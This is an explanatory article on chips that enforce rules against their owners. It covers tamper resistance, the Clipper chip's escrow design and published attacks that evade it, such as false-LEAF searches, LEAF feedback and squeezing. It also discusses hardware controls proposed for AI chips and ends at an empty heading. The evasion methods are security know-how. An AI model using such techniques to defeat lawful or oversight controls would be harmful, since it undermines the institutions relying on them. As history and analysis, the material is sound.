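# Enforcing Rules with Special-Purpose Chips: Key Escrow, Copy Protection and AI Hardware Controls

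## What it takes for a chip to enforce a rule

A rule-enforcing chip lets a device work only within limits set by someone other than its holder. Such chips are common. The card in a satellite-television decoder unlocks only the channels the subscriber has paid for. A printer checks a chip on the ink cartridge and stops printing if the cartridge came from a rival firm. A prepayment electricity meter cuts the supply when the credit runs out. In 1993 the United States government announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but left the police a way to decrypt them. More recently, researchers have proposed controls that would stop artificial intelligence (AI) chips from working in forbidden places or without a valid licence. Rohlf (2024), a security engineer who examined the AI proposals, found them conceptually very similar to digital rights management (DRM), the technology that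 limits how a buyer may copy or play a film.

### The owner as adversary

Most computer security protects the owner of a device from outsiders. A bank and its customer both want to keep thieves out, so the customer has good reason to install updates and report a lost card. When a chip enforces a rule, the likely attacker is the owner, who can keep the device at home for as long as he likes. *The Correctness of Crypto Transaction Sets* (Anderson, 2001) describes this problem for a pay-TV company, whose master key sits on the customer's premises even though the company does not trust the customer not to use it.

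Anderson and Kuhn (1996) argue in *Tamper Resistance* that the critical question is always whether an opponent can get unsupervised access to the device. Their example is the security module in which banks process customers' PINs, at that time a small safe with a computer inside. A service engineer could disable its alarm circuits on one visit and take the keys on the next. Banks did not worry much about this, because they kept the module in a watched computer room and controlled the visits. A decoder, however, sits unwatched in its owner's living room, and the owner can buy several and ruin most of them while learning how to open one. A Cambridge team that reverse-engineered Intel's 80386 processor took two weeks, and usually went through about six copies of a chip before getting it right.

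Owners differ in how much they want to break the rule. Extracting the key from one's own SIM card only makes it possible to charge calls to one's own account, so for years SIM cards had no serious attackers. Other owners have strong reasons, some of them good. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* (2020) describes diabetics who wanted to program their own insulin pumps. The pump's chip accepted commands only from the maker's authorised controller, so a patients' organisation, the Nightscout Foundation, set out to extract the keys. Makers of rival ink cartridges may even have a legal right to break the printer company's lock.

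### Why rule-makers turned to hardware

A rule written in ordinary software does not last long against such an owner. De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research*, a survey of 571 papers, use the term "man-at-the-end" for an attacker who fully controls the machine on which the software runs. He can pause the program, inspect its memory and rewrite its instructions. According to the survey, complete prevention is impossible with current techniques, and the defender can only hope to make the attack unprofitable. Encrypting the program does not change this because, as the computer scientists Tygar and Yee pointed out, the user's machine must decrypt the program in its own memory to run it.

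Limits on use are even simpler to defeat. Suppose a program may run ten times and keeps its count in a file. The owner can copy both on the first day and restore the copies after the tenth run. In *One-Time Programs*, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum looked for a way to prevent this with as little hardware as possible. They proposed a tiny memory device that holds two secret keys and a single tamper-proof bit, set to 0. The user enters a 0 or a 1. The device checks that its bit is still 0, changes it to 1 and outputs the key that matches the user's choice. Any later request produces an error. The program is scrambled, and in outline the user needs one key for each binary digit of the input. Because each device gives up only one of its two keys, the user can collect the keys for only one input, however many times he copies the software.

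An older design, which Goldwasser and colleagues credit to Best (1979) and Kent (1980), puts a whole processor behind a physical shield. The processor holds a secret key, fetches encrypted instructions from outside, decrypts them one at a time and executes them. Goldwasser and colleagues object that this leaves a lot of hardware to protect. Each operation may leak information through its timing or power use (a side channel), and every step uses the same secret key, so one leak would break the whole scheme. Simple hardware is also easier to check for faults.

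Hardware can hide a secret and keep a record that the owner cannot reset, but only if both are inside the protected part. Apple's iPhone 5c locked after ten wrong guesses at the passcode, but it stored the count in a memory chip outside the main processor, where the owner could reach it. In 2016 the Cambridge researcher Sergei Skorobogatov unsoldered that chip, copied its contents, made about half a dozen guesses, restored the old contents and guessed again. The processor encrypted the memory with an internal key, but he did not need to extract the key, because restoring an old copy requires no decryption.

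### Keys, signatures and start-up checks

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Symmetric encryption uses the same key to scramble and unscramble the message. Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone may have the public key, which can only encrypt messages, but the recipient keeps the private key, which decrypts them. A letterbox works similarly, since anyone can post a letter but only the householder can take it out. Public-key encryption is efficient only for short messages, so systems generally use symmetric encryption for longer ones, such as a telephone call or a film.

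A digital signature reverses the roles of the two keys. The signer uses the private key to compute a number that matches one particular document, and anyone with the public key can check the match. A phone uses this method to confirm that a software update came from its maker. Signatures suit rule enforcement because the device needs only the public key, and an owner who reads it out still cannot sign anything. He can try to replace that key with his own, though, or make the chip skip the check. Anderson and Kuhn described how a "glitch", a very short disturbance in a chip's clock or power supply, can corrupt a single instruction, which can be enough to defeat a check of a password or of access rights.

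The damage from breaking into one chip also depends on whether it holds a device key, which belongs to that chip alone, or a key shared by all the chips. Anderson's chapter compares bank cards with pay-TV cards. A thief who breaks into a bank card can loot only that account, but pay-TV cards often hold a universal key, so a pirate who breaks one can make as many counterfeits as he can sell. Broadcasters have a reason to share a key, since they send every household the same signal.

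Secure boot uses signatures to check a device's software as the device starts. A small program, usually fixed in the chip at manufacture, checks the signature on the next piece of software before letting it run; that software checks the next, and so on up to the operating system. Nothing checks the first program, which engineers call the root of trust because every later check depends on it being correct. Many laptops contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), essentially a smartcard chip on the main circuit board, to provide a root of trust.

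Remote attestation lets a distant computer check a chip's identity and the software it is running. The chip signs a statement of both, and the distant computer verifies the signature. A company might admit an employee's laptop to its network only after receiving such a statement. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), NVIDIA's H100 AI processor already has keys fused in at manufacture, secure boot and attestation.

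These checks need physical protection too. Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to open. Tamper-evident hardware shows that someone has opened it, like the seal on a medicine bottle. Tamper-responding hardware erases its secrets when someone breaks in. In the banks' security module, opening the lid triggered switches that cut power to the memory holding the keys.

### Four requirements

A scheme for enforcing a rule through a chip needs four things:

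1. a secret or a check that the owner cannot reach;
2. a function that the owner wants and can get only through the chip;
3. no substitute that offers the function without the rule;
4. someone trusted to hold the controlling keys.

They give a common measure for schemes as different as the Clipper chip, copy protection for video and licences for AI chips.

Even if a chip's key is well hidden, its owner may be able to defeat a rule by blocking the signals that enforce it. Some early pay-TV operators issued cards with every channel switched on, then broadcast signals to switch off the channels a subscriber had not paid for. The card could store the change only if it received a certain voltage through one of its metal contacts. Subscribers covered that contact with tape, cancelled their subscriptions and went on watching. This worked because the channels stayed on by default. If the cards had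 expired without regular renewal, subscribers who blocked the operator's signals would have lost the service.

An owner can ignore a chip that supplies nothing he needs. Anderson asks in his chapter whether people who want to run their own version of Linux have to break the TPM, or can ignore it and deal with the risk of malicious software themselves. The designers of the Clipper chip tried to avoid that outcome by keeping its cipher secret. Speaking for the US standards agency NIST, Kammer (1993) told senators in *1993 Congressional Hearings* that secrecy would prevent anyone from building compatible products without the police access feature. The chip must also withhold the function the owner needs until its internal check has passed. In one generation of pay-TV card, one chip always computed the key for the current programme and passed it to a second chip, which decided whether to release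 it, and pirates tapped the wire between them to get the key.

Even if nobody breaks the chip, a scheme can fail because people use substitutes. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) noted that private buyers remained free to protect their calls by means other than Clipper. Rohlf makes a similar point about AI, arguing that unless every sufficiently powerful processor carries the control, an adversary will get the computing power he needs in the easiest way available. But removing the substitutes gives owners a stronger motive to attack the chip. Europeans had long received *Star Trek* from British satellite broadcasts when the signal was suddenly encrypted in 1993. Viewers in Germany had no legal way to buy it, and many young engineering students there and elsewhere began looking for weaknesses in the cards used to decrypt the signal.

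The last requirement concerns the people and institutions that hold the controlling keys, because they can lift the rule or abuse it, as can anyone who steals the keys. The National Research Council describes an ordinary escrow agent as a disinterested outsider who keeps something of value under rules visible to all parties and is liable for mistakes. Splitting a key between two holders is meant to protect against a single dishonest one. Banks divided the master keys of their security modules between departments in this way, but Anderson's chapter reports that managers often gave both parts to the visiting engineer to save themselves trouble. One dishonest engineer had them type the parts into a laptop that recorded every keystroke. For AI chips, the difficulty is also political. Ansari expects many states to reject a system that lets someone else disable their hardware remotely.

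### Class breaks and classes of attacker

A class break is one attack that defeats every device of a type. *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) explains the idea with door locks. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and success with one lock does not guarantee success with the next. But someone who finds a design flaw in a hotel's electronic locks may be able to make a card that opens every door. If they publish their software, people with no skill can do the same.

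If an attack costs F to work out and m to apply to each further device, an attacker who breaks N devices pays F/N + m per device. In a class break m is close to zero, so even an expensive attack costs little per device when enough people want the result. Anderson estimated that breaking a well-made smartcard in the 2000s would take a year and over a million dollars, with no certainty of success. A pirate who spent a million dollars and sold 200,000 counterfeit cards would have recovered the cost at five dollars a card. Rohlf therefore wants controls on AI chips to make the cost of an attack grow at least in proportion to the number of chips, for example by giving each chip a unique key that an attacker must extract separately.

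F and m both depend on who is attacking. Anderson and Kuhn sort attackers into three classes that IBM engineers published in 1991, and most of the later literature has kept this classification in some form. Clever outsiders are intelligent but may know too little about the system. They have only moderately sophisticated equipment and tend to exploit existing weaknesses. Knowledgeable insiders have specialised training, good instruments and potential access to most of the system. Funded organisations, including states, can assemble teams of specialists, analyse a design in depth and invent new attacks. IBM designed an early version of its 4753 security module to stop knowledgeable insiders, and the later 4758 to stop funded organisations.

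The boundaries have blurred since then. A focused ion beam workstation, which can cut and redraw the wiring on a chip, cost several million dollars in the 1990s; by 2020, according to Anderson's chapter, anyone could rent one for about a hundred dollars an hour. University groups now do work that once required a national laboratory. Calling a chip "secure" therefore means little without specifying the attacker and the attacker's budget. It also helps to ask what the tests covered. The 4758 held the highest US government rating for tamper resistance, but the rating applied only to the hardware. Anderson's group never found a way through that hardware, but they extracted keys and PINs by sending the 4758's banking software a series of permitted commands in an order its designers had not foreseen.

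For AI chips, Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker: commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups and nation-states. Ansari argues that protection against the first two only needs to make evasion more expensive than compliance. States can open and alter individual chips, but doing so thousands of times would be economically implausible even for them. Ansari therefore worries more about a state planting a flaw during design or manufacturing, which would affect an entire production run. The cost argument assumes that each chip has its own secret, since a state would only have to open one chip if they all shared a key.

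## The Clipper chip: how it worked and how it was bypassed

In 1992 the American telephone company AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a device that plugged in between a telephone's handset and base and encrypted ordinary calls. When both callers had one and pressed a button, the two devices agreed on a secret key, turned speech into digital data and scrambled it with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a published cipher with a 56-bit key. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), this made eavesdropping on a call practically impossible at the time, with or without a court order. In a briefing, the FBI's director, Sessions (1993), put the price at about $1,000 a unit, half what the bureau was paying for its own secure telephones.

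The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and designs ciphers for the American government, had developed a different chip at the Justice Department's request. It used a stronger cipher than DES but gave the police a way to decrypt the messages. In December 1992, Davis (1992), in *Use of the Clipper Chip in AT&T TSD 3600 During Phase II*, urged the FBI's director to seek permission again from the Bush White House to ask AT&T to adopt the chip. Davis feared that news of an "exploitable" chip might leak before the incoming Clinton administration had approved the plan, and that the new administration would then disown it. The Clinton administration kept the plan, and on 16 April 1993 the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced the Clipper chip as part of a voluntary programme. AT&T promised the same day to build it into its secure telephones,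 in a press release that Banisar (1993) forwarded to an internet mailing list as *AT&T Press Release on Clipper*.

The Clipper chip appears to have been in development before the government heard about AT&T's TSD-3600. John Podesta, President Clinton's staff secretary, wrote in July 1993 that the government had awarded the contract for the chip's logic design to Mykotronx, a Californian firm, in late 1991, and that essentially the same cipher technology had been under development for more than ten years. AT&T finished testing the TSD-3600 only in mid-1992. Blaze, who then worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, remembers the NSA drawing up the scheme in a hurry once the government heard about the telephone, which probably sped up the project and gave it a first product.

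No law obliged AT&T to cooperate, but the government was a large customer and controlled exports. Sessions's briefing proposed buying 9,000 of the modified telephones for about $9 million, preferably with money from assets forfeited in criminal cases. American firms could sell any encryption at home, but they needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad because the law treated encryption as a munition. Blaze recalls the government making clear that it would never license a cipher it could not break. Clipper offered firms a strong cipher they could export. By September 1994 most foreign buyers could buy it after an initial review.

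### The designers' case

*Key Escrowing Today*, by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid, argues for the chip. Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, had reviewed the cipher for the government, and Smid managed the escrow system at the standards agency NIST. They accepted that telephone users needed protection from eavesdroppers. But they argued that court-approved wiretaps had been essential in solving serious crimes, and that "by rendering communications immune from lawful interception, encryption threatens law enforcement and public safety". They said Clipper would protect users better than DES did against everyone except officials with legal authority to listen.

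Podesta also argued that private buyers had tended to adopt secure products that the government had first developed or standardised for itself. In his view, it therefore made little sense for the government to promote a product that would defeat its own wiretaps once it spread. He conceded that some people would buy other encryption or encrypt their calls twice, but expected the great majority to choose Clipper because it would be good and easy to find.

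Skipjack, the chip's cipher, encrypts data in 64-bit blocks, as DES does, but its key is 80 bits long instead of 56. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker trying them all would have about 16.8 million (2²⁴) times as many to try. The government kept the cipher secret to protect the police access feature, which prevented independent cryptographers from testing it, so it invited five of them, including Denning, to examine the cipher in private. They found no significant risk that it contained a hidden weakness or could be broken by any known attack. The NSA published the cipher on 24 June 1998, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*.

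In February 1994, NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* made the scheme official for unclassified voice, fax and data sent over telephone systems. Use was voluntary, even for federal agencies. A programmed chip cost $26, but AT&T's TSD-3600E, which contained one, sold for more than $1,000. It remained the only full commercial product. According to Blaze's annotated photograph, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, the government was the only major customer and left most of its units unopened in storage for over ten years. A later model, the 3600S, could switch to unescrowed ciphers when it called AT&T telephones that lacked the chip.

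### Inside the Law Enforcement Access Field

Clipper telephones encrypted each call with a new 80-bit session key. Each chip also produced a Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), which the telephone sent with the call. The LEAF was 128 bits long and had three parts.

| Part | Length | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Chip number | 32 bits | The serial number of the sending chip |
| Encrypted session key | 80 bits | The key for this call, encrypted under the sending chip's unit key |
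| Checksum | 16 bits | A number computed from the session key and other values, used to detect tampering |

Each chip had its own unit key, and the government held a copy in escrow. The chip then encrypted the three parts together under a family key, which every compatible chip contained, to hide the chip number and checksum from outsiders. Someone who stole the family key could learn which chips were calling each other but could not follow a conversation, because the session key was also encrypted under the unit key.

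Along with each LEAF, the chip generated a 64-bit initialization vector, a starting value for the cipher that both ends of a call normally have to share. The chip sent the two together as a 192-bit package. The scheme enforced the rule by preventing the receiving chip from decrypting anything until it had loaded a package that passed its check. If a caller left out the LEAF, the receiving telephone could not turn the call back into speech.

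Technicians programmed the chips in a guarded vault at Mykotronx, at a rate of about 120 an hour, while officers from two escrow agencies watched. The agencies were NIST and a division of the Treasury. For each chip a computer generated a random unit key and a second random number of the same length, and combined them by exclusive-or. This operation compares two numbers bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. With a four-bit key the sum might look like this:

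unit key 1011 ⊕ random number 0110 = 1101

One agency kept 0110 and the other 1101. Combining the two by exclusive-or gives 1011 again. Either number alone reveals nothing about the key, because every possible key corresponds to an equally likely number in the other agency's safe. Giving each agency half of the key would have been much weaker, because a dishonest official with 40 of the 80 bits would have had only 40 left to guess. The two sets of numbers together could still be used to decrypt calls from every Clipper telephone, and Sessions's briefing had warned how much depended on guarding them.

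### A wiretap from start to finish

Denning and Smid describe how the police would listen to a Clipper call under the procedures in force in mid-1994:

1. The police take a court order to the telephone company, which routes the suspect's calls to a monitoring site.
2. If the calls appear to be encrypted, an agent feeds them into a decrypt processor, a personal computer with a special circuit board. The processor decrypts the LEAF with the family key and displays the chip number.
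3. The police send the chip number to both escrow agencies, with a certificate stating the legal authority for the wiretap and how long it lasts. A government lawyer confirms that the wiretap is genuine.
4. Two officers from each agency bring its part of the unit key to the site on a floppy disk, sealed in packaging that would show tampering. The processor combines the parts by exclusive-or.
5. With the unit key, the processor decrypts the session key inside the LEAF, and with the session key it decrypts the call. One unit key is enough for both sides of the conversation, because both telephones use the same session key.
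6. When the court order runs out, the agent erases the unit key, and each agency receives confirmation.

The police could record encrypted calls while they waited for a key and decrypt them afterwards. The designers hoped eventually to replace the couriers with electronic transfer and deliver a key within two hours. In mid-1994 only one prototype of the decrypt processor existed, and the agencies had not yet released a key for a real investigation. In their 1995 paper *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, the cryptographers Frankel and Yung foresaw a problem if the chips became as cheap and common as the government wanted. A criminal could buy many devices and switch between them, and the police would need a separate unit key for each.

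### What the receiving chip could check

All this depended on the LEAF containing the real session key. The suspect's own equipment sent the LEAF, so only the receiving chip could block a false one, and that chip could verify very little. It could remove the outer layer of encryption with the family key and read a chip number, but it could not tell whether the number belonged to the caller. It could not decrypt the 80-bit field, because that required the sender's unit key. Giving every chip the unit keys of all the others would have put a copy of the escrow database in every telephone.

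That left the checksum, which the receiving chip could recompute and compare because it already had the session key, the initialization vector and the rest of the LEAF. The checksum was only 16 bits long, so it had 65,536 possible values. If someone sent 128 random bits in place of a LEAF, the receiving chip would decrypt them to another random-looking string, and one time in 65,536 the last 16 bits would match the expected checksum.

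The designers knew this. According to a NIST technical fact sheet (1994), communications engineers at first opposed any checksum, because telephone and radio links introduce errors and a single wrong bit in the LEAF would make a call fail. Industry accepted a checksum on condition that the LEAF stayed within 128 bits. The session key took 80 bits and the chip number 32, which left 16 for the checksum. The designers had first allowed 25 bits for the chip number, but raised this to leave room for several manufacturers.

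### Blaze's experiments

Blaze came to the subject through the NSA. A group from the agency visited Bell Laboratories to answer questions, and let him and his colleague Steve Bellovin post their notes to an internet discussion group. A week later the agency invited him to its headquarters, where he obtained prototypes of its next escrow device and permission to publish whatever he found. The device was a plug-in laptop card for encrypting e-mail and files. Its chip, Capstone, did everything Clipper did and could also agree on keys and sign documents. The card was easier to experiment on than AT&T's telephone because he could send it commands from an ordinary program. With the telephone, he would have had to remove the chip and work out what each pin did.

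Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, asked how the devices stopped people from using Skipjack without a valid LEAF. He fed the card altered LEAFs and noted which ones it rejected, without opening the chip or looking for weaknesses in the cipher. The card rejected a LEAF if any one of its 128 bits was changed, if it was left over from an earlier session key, or if it was paired with the wrong initialization vector. Someone trying to evade escrow therefore could not attach an old LEAF, or one made for a different key, to the call. Nor could they move the checksum from a genuine LEAF to a false one, because the encryption spread every part of the LEAF across all 128 bits.

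### Calls that never send a LEAF

Blaze considered several ways that two people who both want to avoid the police could change the software at both ends. They could encrypt everything a second time with another cipher, but this would hardly keep the government out unless they trusted that cipher, and then they would not need Skipjack. They could instead encrypt only the LEAF, which requires just 128 extra bits of shared secret. They would have to agree on those bits separately, in software, because the card did not let its owner see the key bits it had negotiated.

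In the method Blaze calls LEAF feedback, the sender transmits no LEAF. The receiving chip won't decrypt without one, but it doesn't check which chip made it. Since the receiver also has the session key, he can have his own chip generate a LEAF for that key and then load it back into the same chip.

The remaining problem is the initialization vector. A chip accepts a LEAF only with the vector that was generated alongside it, so the receiver ends up with a different vector from the sender's. How much this matters depends on the way the two of them use the cipher. In cipher block chaining, a common method, the sender combines each block of text with the previous block of ciphertext before encrypting it:

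C₁ = E(P₁ ⊕ IV), C₂ = E(P₂ ⊕ C₁), C₃ = E(P₃ ⊕ C₂), and so on.

To recover the second block of text, the receiver decrypts the second block of ciphertext with the session key and combines the result with the first block of ciphertext, which came over the line. Only the first block of text depends on the initialization vector. The sender can therefore put a dummy block at the front of the message, and the receiver discards it and reads the rest without the vector.

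Output feedback, the method used by the chip in AT&T's telephone, is harder to bypass. The chip encrypts the vector, then encrypts the result, and so on, and combines this stream with the speech, so a wrong vector makes the entire stream wrong. Blaze got round this with another of Skipjack's standard methods, cipher feedback, in which each ciphertext block is the text combined with the encryption of the previous ciphertext block. Suppose the receiver's chip has generated its own vector, IV′. The receiver first encrypts a block of zeros, and the chip returns R = E(IV′). He then starts again from IV′ and enters R ⊕ IV, where IV is the sender's vector, transmitted without its LEAF. The two copies of R cancel and the chip outputs IV. He then enters only zeros, and the chip outputs E(IV), then E(E(IV)), and so on, which is the stream the sender used. The recovery takes two commands to the card,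 however long the message.

LEAF feedback takes almost no time, but both parties have to take part. It is also easy to notice, because a wiretapper will see encrypted traffic with no LEAF attached.

### Searching for a false LEAF

The other attack in Blaze's paper requires only the sender to cheat and works even if the receiver's device is unmodified. The sender generates random 128-bit strings and tests each one on his own card, which performs the same check as the receiver's. On average, it takes 65,536 attempts to find one that passes. He sends this string in place of the LEAF, and the receiver's chip accepts it and decrypts the message normally. When the police decrypt the LEAF with the family key, they find random bits where the chip number and the session key should be.

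Blaze timed the search on a prototype card attached to a Sun workstation. Each trial took about 38 milliseconds, mostly for communication between the computer and the card. The average search would therefore take 65,536 × 0.038 seconds, or about 42 minutes. Several cards can divide the work almost perfectly, so 60 of them would find a false LEAF in under 45 seconds. Blaze built a file-encryption program that ran the search in the background, usually for 30 to 50 minutes, while its user kept working.

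There did not seem to be a quicker way. A common shortcut for such problems, looking for any match between two lists instead of one particular match, would have cut the work to about 256 trials, but it requires reading the checksums, which were encrypted with the family key. A caller also could not do the search in advance, because two telephones normally establish the session key only once the call begins.

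In the cost formula F/N + m from the previous section, F was one researcher's work with a borrowed card, and m was close to zero. Modifying a card-based system took little more than a software change. Blaze expected people to share such changes over the internet as patches that anyone could install, much as they had shared methods for pirating cable television and copying software.

### The government's reply

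Blaze sent a draft to his contacts at the NSA, who took it in good humour. Someone passed a copy to the *New York Times*, and *Flaw Discovered in Federal Plan for Wiretapping* (Markoff, 1994) reported the findings on the front page on 2 June. NIST replied the same day that the chip's designers had always known a determined user could nullify the LEAF, and had accepted this because of the time and trouble involved. It quoted Blaze's remark that the delay, which his draft had put at 28 minutes, was too long for telephone calls. The NSA had already added protections to the production version of the plug-in cards. Denning and Smid mention a counter that could pause or lock the card after too many false LEAFs.

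NIST was right about telephones, and Blaze agreed. AT&T's device had no connection through which an owner could test LEAFs, and it timed out if a valid one did not arrive soon. The published standard covered only telephone systems, but the government was already preparing to use the cards in the Defense Department's e-mail system. A 42-minute delay may not matter for e-mail or a stored file.

NIST also argued that people who wanted to avoid a wiretap would choose something easier, such as an unescrowed device. For the same reason, Denning and Smid dismissed methods that require two cooperating parties. This is a reasonable point about criminals, but it is hard to reconcile with the official reason for keeping Skipjack secret. Podesta had written that secrecy "assures no one can use the algorithm in non-escrowed systems", but LEAF feedback let two people use it without escrow on chips the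 government had approved.

### Possible repairs

The simplest fix would be to slow down the check. If each check took two seconds, a single card would need about 36 hours to find a false LEAF. But sixty cards would need only about 36 minutes, and everyone else would wait two more seconds for each call to connect.

A limit on failed attempts seems a stronger defense, but outsiders could use it to disable cards. If a card disabled itself after 100 false LEAFs, an attacker would ruin about 655 cards for each success. However, a counter inside the chip would not distinguish false LEAFs that came from the owner from those that came from outside. Blaze pointed out that an enemy who could inject noise into a communication line could use the limit to shut down the receiver. Frankel and Yung made the same objection and considered a chip with such a lockout unsuitable for services that must stay available,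 such as the police and ambulances.

A longer checksum would work better. With 32 bits, the average search would take 2³² × 0.038 seconds, or about five years on one card, though a rich attacker with 60 cards could finish in a month. With 64 bits, it would take one card about 22 billion years. But the LEAF had no spare room, and lengthening it to 192 bits would have meant reworking the chips and the protocols and applications that used them. Bellovin suggested instead giving the checksum 16 of the bits used for the encrypted session key. The police would then have to recover the missing bits by trial and error, which Blaze thought would add a few seconds with suitable hardware.

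None of these changes affects LEAF feedback, because it uses only genuine LEAFs. A chip could refuse to load LEAFs it had made, but then a person who encrypted a file could not decrypt it later with the same card, and cheats could get round the restriction by using two cards. The government could also have sold the devices only to people it trusted, but this would have defeated the aim of putting them in general use.

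### The squeezing attack

Frankel and Yung found that an attacker could also use a genuine LEAF taken from someone else's chip. They called this "squeezing" and tried it on two MYK-78T chips mounted on a circuit board built at GTE Laboratories. AT&T's telephone used the same model of chip.

In this attack, an innocent user has chip A and the attacker has chip B. After an ordinary exchange with A, the attacker has the session key, A's initialization vector and A's LEAF. He wants to send his own message with A's LEAF attached. He can't encrypt it with B in the usual way, because B would generate a new vector that doesn't match A's LEAF. Instead, he puts B into decryption mode and loads A's vector and LEAF, which pass the check because they are genuine. In output feedback mode, the chip produces the same stream of numbers whether it encrypts or decrypts, so the attacker feeds B zeros to obtain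 the stream and combines it with his message himself. In the experiment, B accepted and decrypted the resulting transmission with A's LEAF attached.

The police could still read such a message, but only after asking the escrow agencies for A's unit key, even though A's owner had nothing to do with the message. That key would also let them decrypt the owner's other calls. Frankel and Yung imagined a criminal group running a premium-rate telephone line to collect LEAFs from its callers. They also worried that a guilty person might offer a LEAF as an alibi, since people could wrongly take it as proof of where a particular chip had been.

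A's LEAF is valid for only one session key, so the attacker has to arrange another conversation under the same key. This is easy if people enter keys by hand, or if one party chooses the key and sends it to the other. AT&T's telephone used Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which both devices contribute to the key and neither controls the result, so the attacker would generally need an accomplice at the other end. The attack also requires the session key and the LEAF to pass outside the protected chip, as they did with the MYK-78T.

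Two accomplices could do better with a variation called self-squeezing. They agree on a session key K and use a one-way function to derive a second key, K′, from it. Each device makes one LEAF for K and another for K′. They encrypt their conversation under K but transmit the LEAFs for K′. Before decrypting, each replaces the LEAF he receives with his own LEAF for K. The replacement happens in real time, so the method suits telephone calls. A wiretapper sees a normal call with a valid LEAF and the correct chip number, but when he obtains the unit key, recovers K′ and uses it to decrypt the call, he gets noise. If asked, the callers can say they were testing their equipment with random data.

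Neither a longer checksum nor a lockout prevents either version, because every checksum is correct and no chip ever receives a false LEAF. Frankel and Yung proposed that the chips should compute each session key from the identities of the sender and receiver, so that a borrowed LEAF would be useless in any other conversation. To prevent self-squeezing, the protected chips would also have to authenticate the messages themselves. Frankel and Yung thought this would be very demanding, and that for live speech the chips might be able to authenticate only part of the conversation.

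### What the attacks broke

Blaze's methods let users escape the wiretap, but an outsider could not use them to read or alter anyone's messages. They arguably improved users' security by removing one way into the call. Squeezing did not give an eavesdropper the contents of a call either, although it could lead the police to obtain an innocent person's escrowed key.

Blaze, Frankel and Yung attacked the system through the chip's normal connections, without having to defeat its tamper-resistant hardware. None of them needed the family key, a unit key or the design of Skipjack. In 2009 the engineer Travis Goodspeed opened a Clipper chip and photographed its circuits, which Crypto Museum says proved easy. By then the NSA had published Skipjack and nobody was using the escrow system.

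Blaze grouped the properties of an escrow system by how hard they are to change. Implementation properties, such as the speed of a card's check or the lack of a counter, belong to particular devices and programs, and a manufacturer can change them by replacing the part. Architectural properties, such as the 16-bit checksum and the 128-bit LEAF, come from early design decisions, and changing them means rebuilding much of the system. Fundamental properties are those the system needs to serve its purpose. Clipper's included sale to the public and support for the standard methods of encryption.

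Most of the weaknesses Blaze found were architectural or fundamental, and he had not looked for bugs in the prototype. The architecture made the false-LEAF search possible. A longer checksum would have stopped it, but would have required a redesign. LEAF feedback was much harder to fix, because the police are not a party to the call. Once the chips are on sale, the police's only protection is the requirement to load a LEAF before decrypting, and the two callers control everything that goes into and out of the chip. Blaze doubted that anyone could build an escrow system of this kind that resisted every such trick and was still generally useful.

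## Key escrow after Clipper

Fixing the LEAF would still not have given anyone a reason to buy Clipper. Blaze recalls that people objected to the plan almost as soon as the government announced it. Criminals were unlikely to choose encryption that the police had said they could read. Someone would have to guard the database of escrowed keys. Manufacturers would also have to buy a special chip just as ordinary computers were becoming fast enough to encrypt in software, which costs almost nothing to copy.

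Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1998), in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, & Trusted Third Party Encryption*, counted more than 800 encryption products worldwide. Several million people were already using encryption whenever they opened a secure web page. Few of them had any use for escrow. A company may want a spare key to its stored files in case an employee loses the original, but nobody needs a spare key to a telephone call, because the two telephones can set up a new key if the first one fails.

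After Clipper, the government offered easier export licences to firms that promised to build in "key recovery", a broader term for any arrangement that lets a third party read encrypted data. Private companies could hold the keys, and the system could run in software, but key holders had to answer official requests within two hours, day or night.

In 2000, the United States relaxed its export rules and gave up on key escrow. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2015) attributes the change in the rules to pressure from industry, looser controls in Europe, federal appeals court rulings against the American controls, and the growth of electronic commerce. Web software continued to support the weak ciphers that firms had built for export, and these were still causing security flaws in 2015.

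### Micali's fair cryptosystem

Clipper used a sealed chip because the government could not rely on users to hand over the right key. *Fair Public-Key Cryptosystems* (Micali, 1993) showed how to check an escrowed key with mathematics instead, so users could choose their own keys and run the system in ordinary software.

His simplest version uses the Diffie–Hellman system. Everyone knows a large prime number p and a base g. A user chooses a secret key S and publishes P = g^S mod p, which is the remainder when g^S is divided by p. Computing P from S is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way to get from P back to S when p is large. To escrow the key with five trustees, the user picks five random numbers and uses their sum as the secret key:

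S = S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₄ + S₅ (mod p − 1)

For each share he also computes a public piece, t₁ = g^S₁ mod p and so on. Multiplying powers of g adds their exponents, so the public pieces multiply to the public key:

t₁ × t₂ × t₃ × t₄ × t₅ = P (mod p)

The first trustee privately receives the share S₁, checks that it produces the public piece t₁, and signs t₁. The other trustees do the same with their shares. A key centre then multiplies the five signed pieces and approves P only if the product matches it. In a smaller example with three trustees, p = 23 and g = 5, a user might choose the shares 3, 4 and 6, which add up to 13. The public pieces are then 10, 4 and 8. Their product, 320, leaves a remainder of 21 when divided by 23, as does 5¹³.

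As with Clipper's two-part keys, an incomplete set of shares reveals nothing about the secret key. After a court order, all five trustees hand over their shares, and the police add them up to get the key. Micali suggested federal judges as trustees, or a mix of organizations that might include a civil rights group.

He also answered the objection that criminals would use something else. If every mass-produced secure telephone used a fair cryptosystem, he argued, criminals would have to find special equipment and exchange keys without a public directory. This might not stop a large organisation, but it would be a nuisance for two or three people planning their first crime. If the police obtained someone's key and still could not read the messages, they would at least know that the person was using another system.

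Frankel and Yung found a problem with a version based on ElGamal, a related cipher in which the sender needs only the recipient's public key. The police must therefore obtain the keys of the people a suspect writes to in order to read his messages. A criminal could send messages to any number of officials, and the police would need those officials' keys to read them.

### Shadow keys and failsafe escrow

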